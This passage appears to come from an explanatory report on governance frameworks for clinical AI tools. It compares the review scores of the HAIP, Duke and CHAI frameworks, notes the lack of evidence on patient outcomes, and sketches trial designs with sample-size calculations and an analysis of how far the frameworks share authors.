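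HAIP's low rating is relative, since Alami and colleagues divided the 19 frameworks into three groups by score. HAIP lost the most marks on putting the framework into practice, where it received the lowest possible score. But the reviewers scored the research paper, and HAIP published its practical instructions separately as free online guides. A later framework by members of HAIP's team, published in 2026, received 67%, although its five published scores work out at 63%. Either figure puts it in the top group.

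Most of the 19 frameworks had the same weaknesses. Fourteen scored three or less for the methods used to write them. Fourteen recommended that organisations identify a need before choosing a tool, but none gave a way to assess that need. Fourteen mentioned data security, but only six, including HAIP's and Duke's, mentioned data quality. Only the two from HAIP's team recommended monitoring equity, economic effects and staff satisfaction. In the other review, only six of 29 frameworks covered how to evaluate products from outside the organisation, which is what a hospital without its own developers needs most.

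The scores help a hospital choose a framework, but they don't measure whether hospitals that used a highly rated one made better decisions.

### Whether patients are better off

Neither review reports a study that links a governance framework to better health or fewer safety events. *Advancing healthcare AI governance* states that there is limited evidence that frameworks work and calls for randomised trials.

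Health systems' reviews have stopped some tools, though at Stanford the reason was usually cost or a small number of patients, not safety. A rejected tool might have helped people, so researchers would need to know what would have happened if the hospital had used it before counting the refusal as a success.

Comparing hospitals that test their models with those that don't would be misleading, because the hospitals that test are richer, more often belong to hospital systems, and may also have more nurses and better equipment. Reports of safety events are also a poor measure, because a hospital that starts looking for AI errors will find more of them, and one with no governance might report none.

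A randomised trial could avoid the first problem. Researchers would recruit hospitals that wanted help with governance, then randomly choose half to start now and the rest to start a year later. They would have to randomise whole hospitals, since a committee's decisions affect every patient at its hospital. Independent reviewers could then examine a sample of charts in the same way at every hospital, instead of relying on incident reports.

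Such a trial would have to be very large to detect an effect on deaths. Suppose that better governance reduced deaths among sepsis patients from 15% to 14%. With the same 5% risk of a false result and 80% power as in the earlier calculation for alerts, each group would need about 19,400 patients if their outcomes were unrelated. But patients at one hospital share its staff and habits, so each extra patient there adds less information. Researchers allow for this by multiplying the sample by the design effect:

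1 + (m − 1) × ρ = 1 + 599 × 0.01 ≈ 7

Here m is the number of sepsis patients per hospital, and ρ measures how alike outcomes are within a hospital. With 600 patients per hospital and a ρ of 0.01, each group would need about 136,000 patients, or 227 hospitals, for a total of more than 450 hospitals. Enough hospitals use Epic's sepsis model to make this possible, but it would be expensive.

Researchers could test the review process itself with far fewer participants. They could give hospital committees ten invented applications, five of which had a serious hidden fault, such as a sepsis model having been tested only on intensive care patients. Half the committees would use a framework and half would use their usual procedure. If the framework raised the share of faults found from 40% to 60%, about 27 committees in each group would probably be enough to detect the difference, allowing for some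 similarity among each committee's answers. The study would not show whether patients lived longer, but it is hard to see how a framework could protect patients from faulty tools if it did not help committees find the faults.

HAIP could also test whether its Practice Network helps clinics. If more clinics apply than it can take, HAIP could choose among equally suitable ones by lot and follow those not chosen as a fair comparison group. This would add little cost, but with five places a year the comparison could detect only a very large effect.

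### What agreement among the three is worth

Without evidence on outcomes, the agreement among the three frameworks is some support for their recommendations, but it is weaker than agreement among independent groups because Duke had a part in all three. Suppose each group had a 30% chance of recommending a useless step. The chance of all three recommending it would be under 3% if they worked independently, but 30% if two copied the third.

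The three frameworks are only partly independent. They have people from Duke in common, CHAI's blueprint cites Duke's 2022 paper, and the Moore Foundation supported both HAIP and the work on the blueprint. There is no sign that the foundation dictated the content, but a funder can influence a field by choosing whom to support. HAIP and CHAI also drew on people from many other organisations, so neither framework is just a copy of Duke's.

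The same connections affect the reviews. Of the seven American frameworks that Alami and colleagues included, five came from Duke or HAIP's team. Three of the eight frameworks written for individual organisations recommended a silent trial, and all three were from this group. A count of such recommendations may therefore include some of the same people several times. The other review found wider support for silent trials, so the support does not come only from Duke.

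Local validation is supported by stronger evidence than expert agreement. Tests of Epic's sepsis models gave different results at different hospitals, which would justify local testing even if only one framework had recommended it.

Shared authorship may also explain what the frameworks leave out. None of the three requires a budget for each tool or a separate review of whether its purpose is fair. People at a large academic centre may assume that finance and ethics staff will handle these matters, but a small hospital that adopts the same framework may not have such staff.
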